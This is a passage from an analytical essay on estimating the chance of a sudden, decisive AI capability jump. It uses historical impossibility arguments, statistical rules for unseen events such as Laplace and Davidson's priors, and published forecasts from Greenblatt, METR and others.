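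The black-hole debate suggests that they were somewhat too pessimistic. The 1999 argument was wrong and the 2003 argument came into doubt, but neither problem revealed a danger. A disaster would require the machine to make black holes that don't evaporate, that lose their charge and that grow quickly, and it would also require the evidence from dense stars to be misleading. A flaw in one argument makes only one or two of these conditions more likely. This is a reason to think P(X | not A) is small, but it doesn't show that the probability is below 0.15 percent.

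### Setting fire to the atmosphere

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the atomic bomb, asked whether an explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and set off a chain reaction around the world. Hans Bethe, who soon led the project's theorists, recalls in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that he checked the idea and found it "incredibly unlikely". Emil Konopinski then made more detailed calculations at Los Alamos, and Bethe says that before the first test, Trinity, in July 1945, he was completely certain that no such reaction would happen.

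But nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, as Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, point out. The fullest account of the argument is a secret report that Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote in 1946, a year after the test. Air can keep burning only if fusion produces energy faster than the air radiates it away, so they calculated

safety factor = (rate of energy loss) / (rate of energy production)

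at each temperature and found that it was always above 1. It fell to about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees, but the bomb heated the air to only a few million degrees.

They made up for the lack of measurements by exaggerating the danger. For instance, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei fuse as often as their size allows and that every fusion releases the largest possible amount of energy. An ordinary mistake therefore wouldn't have overturned the conclusion. Even so, they called for more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. In the 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to make the measurements, which showed that fusion was less likely than they had assumed.

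The report did overlook one reaction, in which nitrogen absorbs neutrons from a nuclear explosion and turns into radioactive carbon-14. By the 1960s, weapons tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere, but the reaction had nothing to do with ignition. Castle Bravo's designers also overlooked a reaction, and it roughly doubled or tripled the test's yield. An omission matters more when the result is close to the point where the conclusion would change.

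In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck wrote that Arthur Compton, another leader of the project, had agreed to go ahead only if the chance of ignition was below three in a million, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. According to Horgan, Buck reported calculated odds of slightly less than one in three million. Bethe said that Buck had misunderstood Compton and that ignition was "simply impossible".

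Bethe was right about the physics, but "impossible" described only the probability of ignition if the argument was sound, P(X | A). Before Trinity, there was also a chance that the argument was flawed, P(not A). If the chance of a serious flaw was 1 percent and the chance of ignition given a flaw was one in 10,000, the risk from a flawed argument would have been one in a million, within the limit Buck reported. If the chance of ignition given a flaw was one in 1,000, the risk would have been ten in a million, above that limit. Nobody could have used the physics to calculate the chance of ignition given a flaw, because that chance applies only if the physics is wrong.

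### Superconductors above 30 kelvin

The impossibility arguments about colliders and the atmosphere seem to have reached the right conclusion. Physicists' belief in a limit on superconductors did not.

A superconductor carries electricity with no resistance, but only below a critical temperature. In 1911, mercury became the first known superconductor, with a critical temperature of 4.2 kelvin (K). The highest known critical temperature reached 23.3 K in 1973 and stayed there for 13 years, according to the American Physical Society. In the standard theory, from 1957, an electron distorts the lattice of atoms around it, and the distortion attracts a second electron. The two form a pair that can move without resistance.

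*Temperatures rising* (Cartwright, 2018) explains that physicists widely took this theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 K. In *Understanding Superconductivity*, McKelvey recalls asking Bernd Matthias, who had helped discover the best superconductors of the time, when the record temperature might pass 77 K. Matthias thought that even 40 K was unlikely in their lifetimes and might be close to the ultimate limit.

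The best-known argument for such a limit came from Marvin Cohen and Philip Anderson in 1972. *Vitaly Ginzburg and High Temperature Superconductivity* (2007), a memoir by a former member of Ginzburg's group in Moscow, restates it in modern terms. Let λ be the strength of the attraction between electrons, μ the strength of their repulsion, and E the energy scale of the repulsion, expressed as a temperature. The dielectric function, ε, is the factor by which a material weakens a static electric field. Cohen and Anderson held that a crystal is stable only if ε is positive, which roughly means that λ can't exceed μ. Setting λ equal to μ and choosing the most favourable value for everything else gives

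highest critical temperature ≈ E × e^(−4 − 3/λ).

If E is 50,000 K, this is about 46 K when λ is 1 and about 2 K when λ is 0.5.

The mistake was in the condition for stability. Stability requires 1/ε to be less than 1, so ε can be negative as well as greater than 1. David Kirzhnits proved this in 1976, and he and his colleagues later showed that ε is negative at some wavelengths in many ordinary materials. Without the requirement that λ stay below μ, the limit disappears.

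The belief persisted after the mistake was corrected. According to Sadovskii (2025), in *Upper limit for superconducting transition temperature in electron-phonon superconductors*, most physicists still believed in a ceiling of 30 to 40 K in 1986, although critics had objected to Cohen and Anderson at once. These physicists were also more certain than Cohen and Anderson, who, according to *Dielectricity and Hard Phonons*, did not claim that there could be no exceptions.

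In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller of IBM reported signs of superconductivity at unexpectedly high temperatures in a copper oxide. Nobody cited their paper that year. By 1987 related materials were superconducting at 93 K, and over 1,000 papers had cited it. Electrons in these materials probably don't pair up through the ordinary mechanism. If so, even a valid limit on that mechanism would not have applied to them. The clearest refutation of the limit itself came in 2015, when hydrogen sulphide became superconducting at 203 K under about 1.5 million times atmospheric pressure, apparently through the ordinary mechanism.

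So the argument contained an error that checking the equations could reveal, but people also applied it to materials it didn't cover, which that check could not reveal.

Yet finding the error did not produce a better superconductor. Ginzburg's group hoped to raise the critical temperature by pairing electrons through a different mechanism, which Ginzburg and William Little had proposed in 1964. According to Sadovskii, nobody has achieved this experimentally, and the discovery of the copper oxides had little to do with the idea. A forecaster who accepted Kirzhnits's proof in 1976 would still have had only the historical record to extrapolate from. Between 1911 and 1973 the record critical temperature had risen by about 0.3 K a year, and at that rate it would have reached 93 K in about 2199. The forecaster would have been right that 93 K was possible, but could reasonably have thought it unlikely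 by 1987.

The breakthrough was also far from decisive. The materials were hard to use, and a one-kilometre power cable in the German city of Essen was thought to be the longest of its kind in any grid when it entered service in 2014. *Pressure quench increases superconducting transition temperature* (Dumé, 2026) reports that the record at ordinary pressure is now 151 K. Physicists have since suggested several new upper limits, and *Heuristic bounds on superconductivity and how to exceed them* (Hofmann, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2021) constructs theoretical models that break three of them.

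### Limits claimed for AI

Someone might argue that no hidden technique could cause a decisive jump in AI capability on a few chips. Developers have made their systems much more capable mainly by using far more computing power, and even the best new algorithms, such as the transformer, have helped mostly at large scale. On this argument, more computing power is therefore the only route to much more capable AI.

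The calculations behind this argument are fairly easy to check. The model is less secure, because researchers measured the transformer's growing advantage on very small systems and extrapolated a long way. The theory is the weakest part, because it applies regularities found in one paradigm to every possible way of learning, which resembles the second mistake about superconductors.

The human brain is also a counterexample to the strictest version of the claim. By the estimate in the previous section, it performs about a seventieth as many operations in a lifetime as GPT-4 used in training. If that is roughly right, learning at a human level doesn't require more computing than developers already use. A weaker version, that nobody will soon find out how to do it with so little computing, may well be true, but this is a forecast and doesn't show that the discovery is impossible.

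Let X be a decisive jump on cheap hardware within 20 years, and suppose that it can't happen if the argument is sound. Someone might reasonably give the argument a 30 percent chance of being flawed. Then

P(X) = 0.3 × P(X | not A).

If P(X | not A) is 0.1 percent, the answer is 0.03 percent, and if it is 10 percent, the answer is 3 percent. Narrowing that range would help much more than refining the 30 percent.

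P(X | not A) can be small, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. If the conclusion is false, there is another route to much more capable AI, but it may need just as much hardware, and people may not find it for a century. When researchers refuted two hardness hypotheses in 2026, the new algorithms had no immediate practical use. Suppose a flawed argument has a 50 percent chance of having a false conclusion, and the questions about discovery, warning, speed and decisiveness each have a 20 percent chance of a yes, given a yes to the ones before. Then P(X | not A) is 0.08 percent.

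The same formula applies to Byrnes's premise that language models will never reach superintelligence, which is also a claim about what a technique can't do. Someone who is 80 percent convinced of it should assign the other 20 percent to futures in which language models might reach superintelligence first, perhaps with plenty of warning.

A reasonable starting point for P(X | not A) is the probability someone would have given X if they had never heard the argument. Discovering a flaw can justify going slightly higher. Suppose they would have given a technique a 1 percent chance of existing. If it exists, any argument that it can't exist must be flawed. If it doesn't exist, perhaps 80 percent of the arguments people offer against it are flawed anyway. Learning that one of these arguments is flawed should then raise the probability to

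0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.8) ≈ 1.25 percent.

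## Estimating the probability of something that has never happened

Many of the calculations so far need a starting probability, which usually comes from past frequency. But no AI system has ever made a decisive jump, so that frequency is zero, and no evidence can raise a starting probability of zero.

Statisticians have several ways to get a better estimate from a record with no events. AI research is usually dated from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so the field has gone 70 years without a decisive jump. The table shows estimates from different methods of the chance of such a jump in the next year.

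| Method | Calculation | Chance in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| Past frequency | 0/70 | 0 |
| Rule of three | 3/70 | At most about 4.3% |
| Laplace's rule of succession | 1/(70 + 2) | 1.4% |
| Davidson's rule, starting from 1/300 | 1/(300 + 70) | 0.27% |

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance of a jump in any one year. If p never changes and the years are independent, the chance of 70 years without a jump is (1 − p)⁷⁰. The rule of three looks for the value of p at which such a clean record would have had only a 5 percent chance:

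(1 − p)⁷⁰ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives 70 × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/70, or 4.3 percent (4.2 percent without the approximations). Medical researchers use the same shortcut for side effects. A drug that harms none of 300 patients may still harm up to one in a hundred.

A clean record would have been surprising if the yearly chance were above 4.3 percent. This doesn't mean there is a 95 percent probability that the chance is below 4.3 percent, because the probability of each value of p also depends on how plausible it was before we saw the record. For example, the rule gives the same 4.3 percent limit for a Martian landing, which also hasn't happened in the past 70 years, regardless of how implausible a landing was to begin with.

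The rule is most useful for showing how little a clean record can exclude. Lowering the bound to 0.1 percent a year would take 3,000 years without an event, so anyone who puts the yearly chance of a decisive jump that low must be relying on something besides the clean record.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wanted the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. He began by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Each clean year then makes the high values less plausible. After n clean years, the chance that the next one is clean too is

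∫(1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹ dp / ∫(1 − p)ⁿ dp = (n + 1)/(n + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The chance of a jump is whatever remains, 1/(n + 2). With n = 70 that is 1/72, or about 1.4 percent. The result is the same as if we had added two imaginary years to the record, one with a jump and one without, and then taken the frequency.

The chance of at least one jump in the next m years is m/(n + m + 1), which gives 12 percent for the next ten years and 50 percent for the next seventy. For any event that has not happened in a given period, Laplace's rule gives roughly even odds that it will happen in the next period of the same length, however implausible the event is.

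### What Davidson objected to

Tom Davidson (2021) applied Laplace's rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. By 2020, researchers had tried for 64 years without success, so the rule gave a 20 percent probability of AGI by 2036. Davidson thought this was too high and found two faults in the method.

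The rule's worse fault is that its initial estimate is too high. A participant at Dartmouth who used it would have given AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving in the first year and a 91 percent chance within ten. Ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed so quickly. Decades of failure have since lowered the estimate, but the rule ignores the good reason there was to be sceptical before anyone had failed.

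The 70 years without a jump are also evidence against Laplace's starting assumption. Under that assumption, the chance of such a record was only 1 in 71. Under Davidson's version, described below, the chance of a jump in the first year was 1 in 300, and the chance of the same record was 81 percent. Someone who began with equal confidence in the two assumptions should now assign Laplace's a probability of less than 2 percent.

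The other fault is that the answer depends on what counts as a trial. Laplace's rule would have given AGI an 83 percent chance of arriving in the first decade if each trial lasts two years, and 99 percent if each lasts a month. There is no obvious reason to prefer one length to another. But this problem mostly affects predictions made in 1956. After 70 years without AGI, the chance for the next year is about 1.4 percent whether a trial lasts two years, one year or one month. Using a different kind of trial, such as a unit of research effort, can still change that figure a great deal.

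### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson keeps Laplace's method but lets the forecaster choose four things:

- The first-trial probability, 1/N, is the chance of success on the first attempt.
- The number of virtual successes, v, controls how firmly the forecaster holds that first estimate.
- The start date determines when failures begin to count.
- The trial definition determines what one attempt is.

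The formula comes from imaginary observations again. Suppose the forecaster begins as if they had already seen vN trials, of which v succeeded. After n real failures, the proportion of successes is

v/(vN + n) = 1/(N + n/v).

Laplace's rule is the case where N = 2 and v = 1. With N = 300 and v = 1, the forecaster starts by giving even odds of success within 299 years. After 70 years without success, the probability of success in the next year is 1/370, or 0.27 percent.

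The estimate was 0.33 percent before any failures, and seventy years without success have lowered it by only about a fifth, because someone who expects a project to take centuries learns little from its first few decades. Davidson draws the same lesson about AGI. The failures so far could not justify a belief in 2021 that AGI was very unlikely by 2036. Anyone who believed this must have expected AGI to take hundreds or thousands of years from the outset.

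He chose v by asking how much a reasonable person would learn from failure. Suppose someone's initial estimate is 1/100. With v = 0.1, fifty failures would lower it to 1/600, although fifty failures in a row would not be very surprising. With v = 10, a hundred failures would lower it only to 1/110, even though such a run had only a roughly 37 percent chance of happening. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1. In the 70-year example, going from the bottom to the top of that range changes the answer only from 0.23 to 0.27 percent.

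The choice of start date affects the estimate much less when Davidson weights each year by the technological progress made in it. One could argue that people have been trying to automate their work since about 5000 BC. If every year counts equally, that start date adds nearly 7,000 years of failure and cuts the estimate to about 1 in 7,300. With the weighting, everything before 1956 amounts to only 139 modern years, and the estimate is about 0.2 percent, not far from the original.

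### Where the 1 in 300 comes from

That leaves the first-trial probability, which matters most. Davidson drew it from four reference classes.

| Reference class | What he took from it | First-trial probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Eleven successes took a median of 75 years | At least 1/3,000; perhaps 1/300, or 1/50 on an optimistic view |
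| Transformative technologies that fields were pursuing in 2020 | He counted ten and expected less than half a success in a decade | Below 1/100 |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | About two in history | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | How often an open one falls in a given year | About 1/170 |

He favoured a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess, and called all four arguments fairly weak. The last argument is also dated, because it relies on how quickly mathematicians solved conjectures before they had AI systems to help.

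A common complaint is that a number chosen this way is arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a sympathetic explanation of the method, warns that the result depends very heavily on this one input and that the choice of reference classes is subjective. For example, starting from 1/50 gives a 0.83 percent chance of a jump next year, while starting from 1/3,000 gives 0.03 percent. Davidson thought both starting points just about defensible, and 70 years of evidence do little to narrow the gap between the resulting estimates.

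The first-trial probability in Davidson's version is arbitrary, but so is the one half that Laplace's rule assumes, which is also much less plausible. The rule of three doesn't need a first-trial probability, but only because it doesn't produce an estimate. Davidson's version at least makes the assumption explicit, so other people can dispute it.

A bigger problem with using his 1/300 here is that it was meant for AGI, which could arrive without a decisive jump if progress were gradual and several companies reached it at about the same time. Someone who thinks one in ten routes to AGI would involve such a jump might start from 1/3,000 instead, which gives the 0.03 percent above. For comparison, the average rate of large, robust discontinuities in the AI Impacts data was 0.1 percent a year per trend.

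Davidson's forecasts are now out of date. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 8 percent, and he found anything from 1 to 18 percent plausible. He deliberately ignored how capable AI systems already were. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term figures too high, since the best systems were nowhere near AGI, but it now makes them too low. Training compute has also grown faster than he assumed in his conservative case, in which the most expensive training run by 2036 would cost $100 million and, at the prices he expected, use about 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ in training, and at the fivefold yearly growth described earlier, the largest runs would have passed his figure in about 2025.

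### The Good-Turing estimate

All these methods treat the event as something we can name in advance. The statistician I. J. Good published a different approach in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had broken codes during the war. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a kind nobody has seen before:

P(new kind) ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations)

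Suppose someone sorts 40 past advances in AI by the type of idea behind them. Nineteen are changes to network design, ten are better data, six are new training methods, and the other five are each the only one of their type. The estimated chance that the next advance will be of a new type is 5/40, or about 12.5 percent.

To see why this works, suppose we remove one of the 40 advances at random. The chance that its type doesn't appear among the other 39 is one in eight, because five of the 40 are singletons. If the order of the advances carries no information, the latest advance is like one picked at random, so it had the same chance of being a new type when it arrived. The next advance should have about the same chance.

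The formula gives the catch-all hypothesis a probability based on data, which it usually lacks. But it estimates only the chance that the next advance will be a new type of idea, whether that idea saves 2 percent of a computing bill or overturns the field. To account for impact, a forecaster also has to know what proportion of new types are decisive. If it is one in a thousand, the chance that the next advance is both new and decisive is 1 in 8,000, but the 40 cases provide no evidence for that proportion.

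The estimate also depends on how finely someone sorts the advances. It is 100 percent if every advance is its own type and zero if they all count as "better software". It is also zero for the original question, because 70 years without a jump are 70 observations of a single type. The method needs some rare events in the record before it can be used to estimate the probability of rarer ones.

### The urn of inventions

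In his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most are white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity can't put a ball back once it has drawn it. It has drawn many without finding a black one, which Bostrom attributes mostly to luck. If anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from household materials, physicists would have learned this only by making the discovery.

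A decisive jump in AI need not be a black ball, but the same statistics apply. Suppose there have been 1,000 important draws and none was black. By the rule of three, up to 0.3 percent of the balls could be black. At that share, the probability of at least one black ball in the next 1,000 draws would be 95 percent. Laplace's rule gives 50 percent. So a civilisation that has survived 1,000 inventions has decent evidence that it will survive the next ten, but not much evidence about the next thousand.

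Even this assumes that the urn is well mixed. Inventors find easy things first, so later draws come from deeper in the urn, where the proportion of dangerous discoveries may be different. Chemists made explosives for a thousand years before anyone built a nuclear one. The deeper layers could also be safer, but either way, we can infer less about future discoveries from past ones.

### When a bad draw leaves nobody to count it

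Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a gap in the case for collider safety that also affects reasoning about the urn. If drawing a black ball kills everyone, anyone who looks back will see that none has been drawn, however many the urn contained.

To put this in symbols, let s be the probability that a catastrophe leaves people around to record it. In any year, observers continue to exist either because nothing happens, with probability 1 − p, or because something happens and they survive it, with probability ps. The chance of a clean record over n years, given that there is someone to read it, is

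[(1 − p)/(1 − p + ps)]ⁿ.

When s = 1, this is the ordinary (1 − p)ⁿ. When s = 0, it is 1 for every value of p below 1, so a clean record provides no evidence about p and sets no upper bound on it. After 70 years without a catastrophe, the 95 percent upper bound on p is about 4 percent if all catastrophes leave observers, 8 percent if half do, and 30 percent if one in ten does.

The more an estimate relies on the clean record, the more it changes when that record is discarded. Laplace's rule would return to 50 percent a year, which is absurd, while Davidson's estimate would rise only from 1/370 back to 1/300. This is another reason to prefer a method whose low estimate rests on something other than survival.

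Not everyone accepts the correction. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a condemned man who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. Although he couldn't have observed any other outcome, he should still suspect that they meant to miss. By the same reasoning, our survival is some evidence that the world is fairly safe. Those who agree can count their own existence as evidence by multiplying the expression above by (1 − p + ps)ⁿ, the chance that any observers remain. This cancels the correction and leaves the ordinary (1 − p)ⁿ. However, in its general form, this principle also favours any theory on which the universe contains enormous numbers of observers, an implication that Bostrom and others find hard to believe.

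For AI, the dispute may matter less than it seems. Many decisive jumps would leave people alive to notice them, so s is probably well above zero. Researchers can also look for evidence that isn't biased by our having survived, as Tegmark and Bostrom did with the date of the Earth's formation. The equivalent for AI would be smaller jumps, too weak to kill anybody.

### Counting effort instead of years

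The urn model also makes it clear that we should count draws rather than years. Counting by year gives 1957, when a few dozen people worked on AI, the same weight as 2026. Davidson assumed the field grew about 11 percent a year, based on the number of published papers. If it had grown at that rate since 1956, about 65 percent of all AI research would have been done in the past ten years.

If each researcher-year counts as one trial, next year's work adds about 11 percent to the total so far. Laplace's rule then puts the chance of a jump next year at 0.11/1.11, or about 10 percent, which is seven times the answer from calendar years. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 28 percent. When Davidson switched from calendar years to researcher-years in applying Laplace's rule to AGI, the probability of AGI by 2036 rose from 20 to 71 percent.

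Those figures are too high, partly because of Laplace's starting point and partly because equal amounts of work don't bring equal amounts of progress. Ideas get harder to find. Davidson used a standard model from economics,

rate of progress = δ × L × A^φ,

where L is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology, δ is a constant and φ is less than 1. In this model each 1 percent increase in the total research done so far raises A by the same percentage. Davidson therefore made a 1 percent increase the trial. A field that grows at a steady percentage rate gets the same number of trials every year, but a fast-growing field gets more of them than a slow one.

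He took the long-run growth rate of American research, 4.3 percent a year, as typical. AI research is growing at 11 percent a year, so it gets about two and a half times as many trials a year as a typical field.

| One trial is | Rule of three | Laplace | Davidson, from 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 4.3% | 1.4% | 0.27% |
| A 1% increase in total research | 4.3% | 1.4% | 0.52% |
| One researcher-year | 28% | 10% | Needs a new first-trial probability |

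In the middle row, Laplace's figure is unchanged because the extra trials lower the estimated chance of success per trial but add more trials next year, and the two effects cancel out. Davidson's figure nearly doubles because it depends less on past failures. The percentage count seems the most sensible of the three, because in many fields the number of researchers has grown exponentially while progress has stayed roughly steady, which would be unlikely if every researcher-year contributed equally.

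But it is unclear who counts as a researcher now that AI systems do part of the work. The best evidence of their contribution is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. On the company's own benchmark index, the rate was 1.9 times as high, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to passages quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

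If next year brings as many attempts as two years did at the old pace, Davidson's calendar estimate rises from 0.27 to 0.54 percent and Laplace's from 1.4 to 2.7 percent. METR would not be surprised by a true speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times, so Davidson's figure could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.81 percent. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated speed-up drops to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other laboratories, which would make Davidson's figure 0.38 percent.

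A factor of two may be too high. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's reservations, including that the index favours tasks whose results are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Staff who used the strongest internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, and multiplying the number of trials by 12 would be a mistake.

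The cause of the speed-up matters too, if we want to know how many trials to expect later. METR's tentative figure is that AI accounts for 80 percent of it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues for less than half. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a company whose researchers become more productive will want to buy more of it. In the model Tadepalli uses,

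software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45.

Doubling labour alone then raises progress by only 46 percent, and doubling progress through labour alone takes 3.5 times as much labour. If Tadepalli is right, the number of attempts in future years will depend about as much on the supply of chips as on how clever the AI researchers become.

None of these measurements counts attempts at a hidden technique. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people trying to make a training script run faster needed about 4.4 hours with Anthropic's Fable 5 to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6. A laboratory that does this sort of work twice as fast can make twice as many attempts to improve what it already has, but it may make no more attempts than before at a brain-like learning algorithm unless someone there assigns AI agents to one.

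## Published probabilities for a sudden AI breakthrough

Several people have estimated the chance of a sudden jump by judgement instead of a formula such as Davidson's. Others have published forecasts of fast AI progress, which readers easily mistake for estimates of a sudden jump. The figures range from about 3 to 65 percent, and much of the spread comes from differences in how sudden the advance must be, who makes it and by when.

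### Greenblatt's three figures

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave the most precise estimates in a 2025 reply to Byrnes. He thought it very unlikely, "maybe 3%", that a small team would build a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in less than two weeks. The estimate covers only teams that have less computing power than 32 H100s (a common data-centre chip) and succeed before any larger, better-resourced group creates powerful AI. It also assumes that other groups aren't deliberately holding back for a sustained period, for example because of regulation.

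This event is close to the extreme version of Byrnes's scenario. In two weeks, 32 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed perform about 1.5 × 10²² operations, and Byrnes expects the new paradigm to need about 2 × 10²².

Greenblatt's main reasons are that computing power drives much of AI progress, so new abilities will probably appear first on large clusters, and that a poor version of a technology usually comes before a good one. His estimate doesn't depend much on language models leading to human-level AI. If human-level AI arrives before 2035, he gives only about a 65 percent chance that language models were the main route. That leaves plenty of room for a new paradigm, but he doubts that one would take over in two weeks.

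He also thinks the enormous investment in AI is evidence against a sudden jump, because people who expected gradual progress predicted such investment, while people who expected a sudden jump made almost no prediction about it. He would shift the odds by about two to one towards gradual progress. That would lower a 50 percent probability of a sudden jump to 33 percent, but a 95 percent probability only to 90 percent.

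Greenblatt says his 3 percent estimate is not very "reflectively stable", meaning that further thought could easily change it. In a forecast, he would go slightly higher to defer to people who find the scenario more plausible. Arguing over whether the right figure is 2 percent or 5 therefore makes little sense.

His other two figures are for a sudden algorithmic advance worth at least two years of overall AI progress (perhaps a 400-fold rise in effective compute). He gives this about a 10 percent chance of happening before AI can fully automate AI research, and about a 20 percent chance of happening before AI is far beyond human level. The advance could come from anyone, using any amount of hardware. If it hasn't happened by the time AI can automate the research, the two figures imply about an 11 percent chance that it will happen later (10 points out of the remaining 90). He thinks people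 in AI safety somewhat underrate this possibility, which becomes more likely as computing power grows and AI does more of the research.

A 400-fold gain is a demanding threshold. Reasoning models brought a far smaller gain, and the transformer took years to come close to the threshold. The thousandfold gain that Byrnes expects would easily exceed it.

### How many breakthroughs are missing

In a 2023 talk, Yudkowsky said that AI smarter than humanity would arrive after "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers" (*A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*). He called this a wild guess, gave no probability, and said that nobody knows how to calculate the date.

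Existing methods may already be enough. If one breakthrough is missing, its effect could be sudden, because the first system to have it would also start with the advantages of current models, which already know far more than any person and think much faster. One participant in an online discussion of the talk doubted that the effect would be sudden, since the first version of the missing piece would probably work badly. The participant still gave about 10 percent to a breakthrough that takes AI from well below "very powerful" to that level within a month, and about 40 percent to a milder possibility, in which very powerful AI arrives during a period of unusually fast progress brought on by a method less than a year old.

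The count could also be much higher than two. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), argues that a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas, which evolution found through a very long search and people mostly haven't discovered. His opponent in that debate, Abram Demski, gave a probability of about 50 percent to fast, self-improving general intelligence by 2029. Someone in the audience objected that Demski can suggest a fix for any obstacle a critic names, so he should expect further obstacles that nobody has named. Demski replied that AI developers can fail and try again as often as they like. That is a good reason to think obstacles won't stop progress forever, but each one takes time to overcome, which gives other people more warning.

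A sudden jump from one idea is therefore most plausible if the number of missing ideas is small but not zero. Nobody seems to have firm grounds for estimating that number. Demski admits that his median date for superintelligence has varied from years to decades away, depending on which colleagues he had talked to.

Byrnes expects a new paradigm but has not given a probability that it will arrive suddenly. When pressed for a number in an interview in early 2026, he gave a 90 percent probability that AI leads to catastrophe, but that could follow a slow advance as well as a fast one. He may also disagree with Greenblatt less than it seems. He estimates that the final step will take between zero and two years, so he could accept 3 percent for two weeks and still think six months is quite likely.

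### Forecasts of other events

The late-2026 forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concern the speed of AI progress, not a hidden technique. Responding to METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, Lifland and colleagues now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather do without any human researchers, even the world's best, than do without AI. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

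Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, is a little more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 percent, though not far below. Earlier that year, Greenblatt raised his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15 percent to a bit below 30. He gave the new figure in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" means software engineering) and again warned that his guess was unstable.

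| Forecaster | Event | Deadline or condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2025 | A small team with under 32 H100s goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks | Before a larger group has powerful AI; others not holding back | About 3% |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | A sudden jump worth two years of progress | Before AI fully automates AI research | About 10% |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | The same jump | Before AI is far beyond human level | About 20% |
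| Redwood Research, 2026 | AI fully automates AI research | By the end of 2028 | A bit below 30% |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher | In 2027 | Under 50% |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks | Before 2028; no substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% |

Greenblatt's 3 percent is compatible with the 35 to 65 percent in the last row, because AI can overtake experts within a year through ordinary improvements at large companies. The last three rows do reflect some real disagreement, though Greenblatt made his estimate before METR's report came out.

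Confusion over definitions also affects the wider debate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND, cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Definitions of takeoff speed differ too. Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if AI goes from human level to superintelligence within days, while Christiano calls it slow if the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles within one. An AI could improve enormously inside a laboratory without affecting the economy for some time, so the two definitions may classify the same events differently.

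Dwarkesh Patel's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026) debates a different question, whether human-level AI would lead to billions of superintelligences within about a year. Patel had long doubted it because he expected shortages of computing power and of data from human experts to slow the process. Someone could share that doubt and still worry about a hidden technique that needs little computing power or expert data.

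Better definitions would not remove all the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who work in the same organisation with the same data often reach very different conclusions.

### An illustration from the five questions

The five questions about existence, discovery, warning, speed and decisiveness offer another way to estimate the probability. The answers in this table are invented for illustration and apply to the next ten years. Each answer assumes a yes to the questions above it. Answers in the low column are half those in the middle column, and answers in the high column are double those in the middle column.

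| Question | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there such a technique within reach? | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Will someone find it in that time? | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Will it come before weaker versions alert others? | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Will it work fast on hardware that is already available? | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
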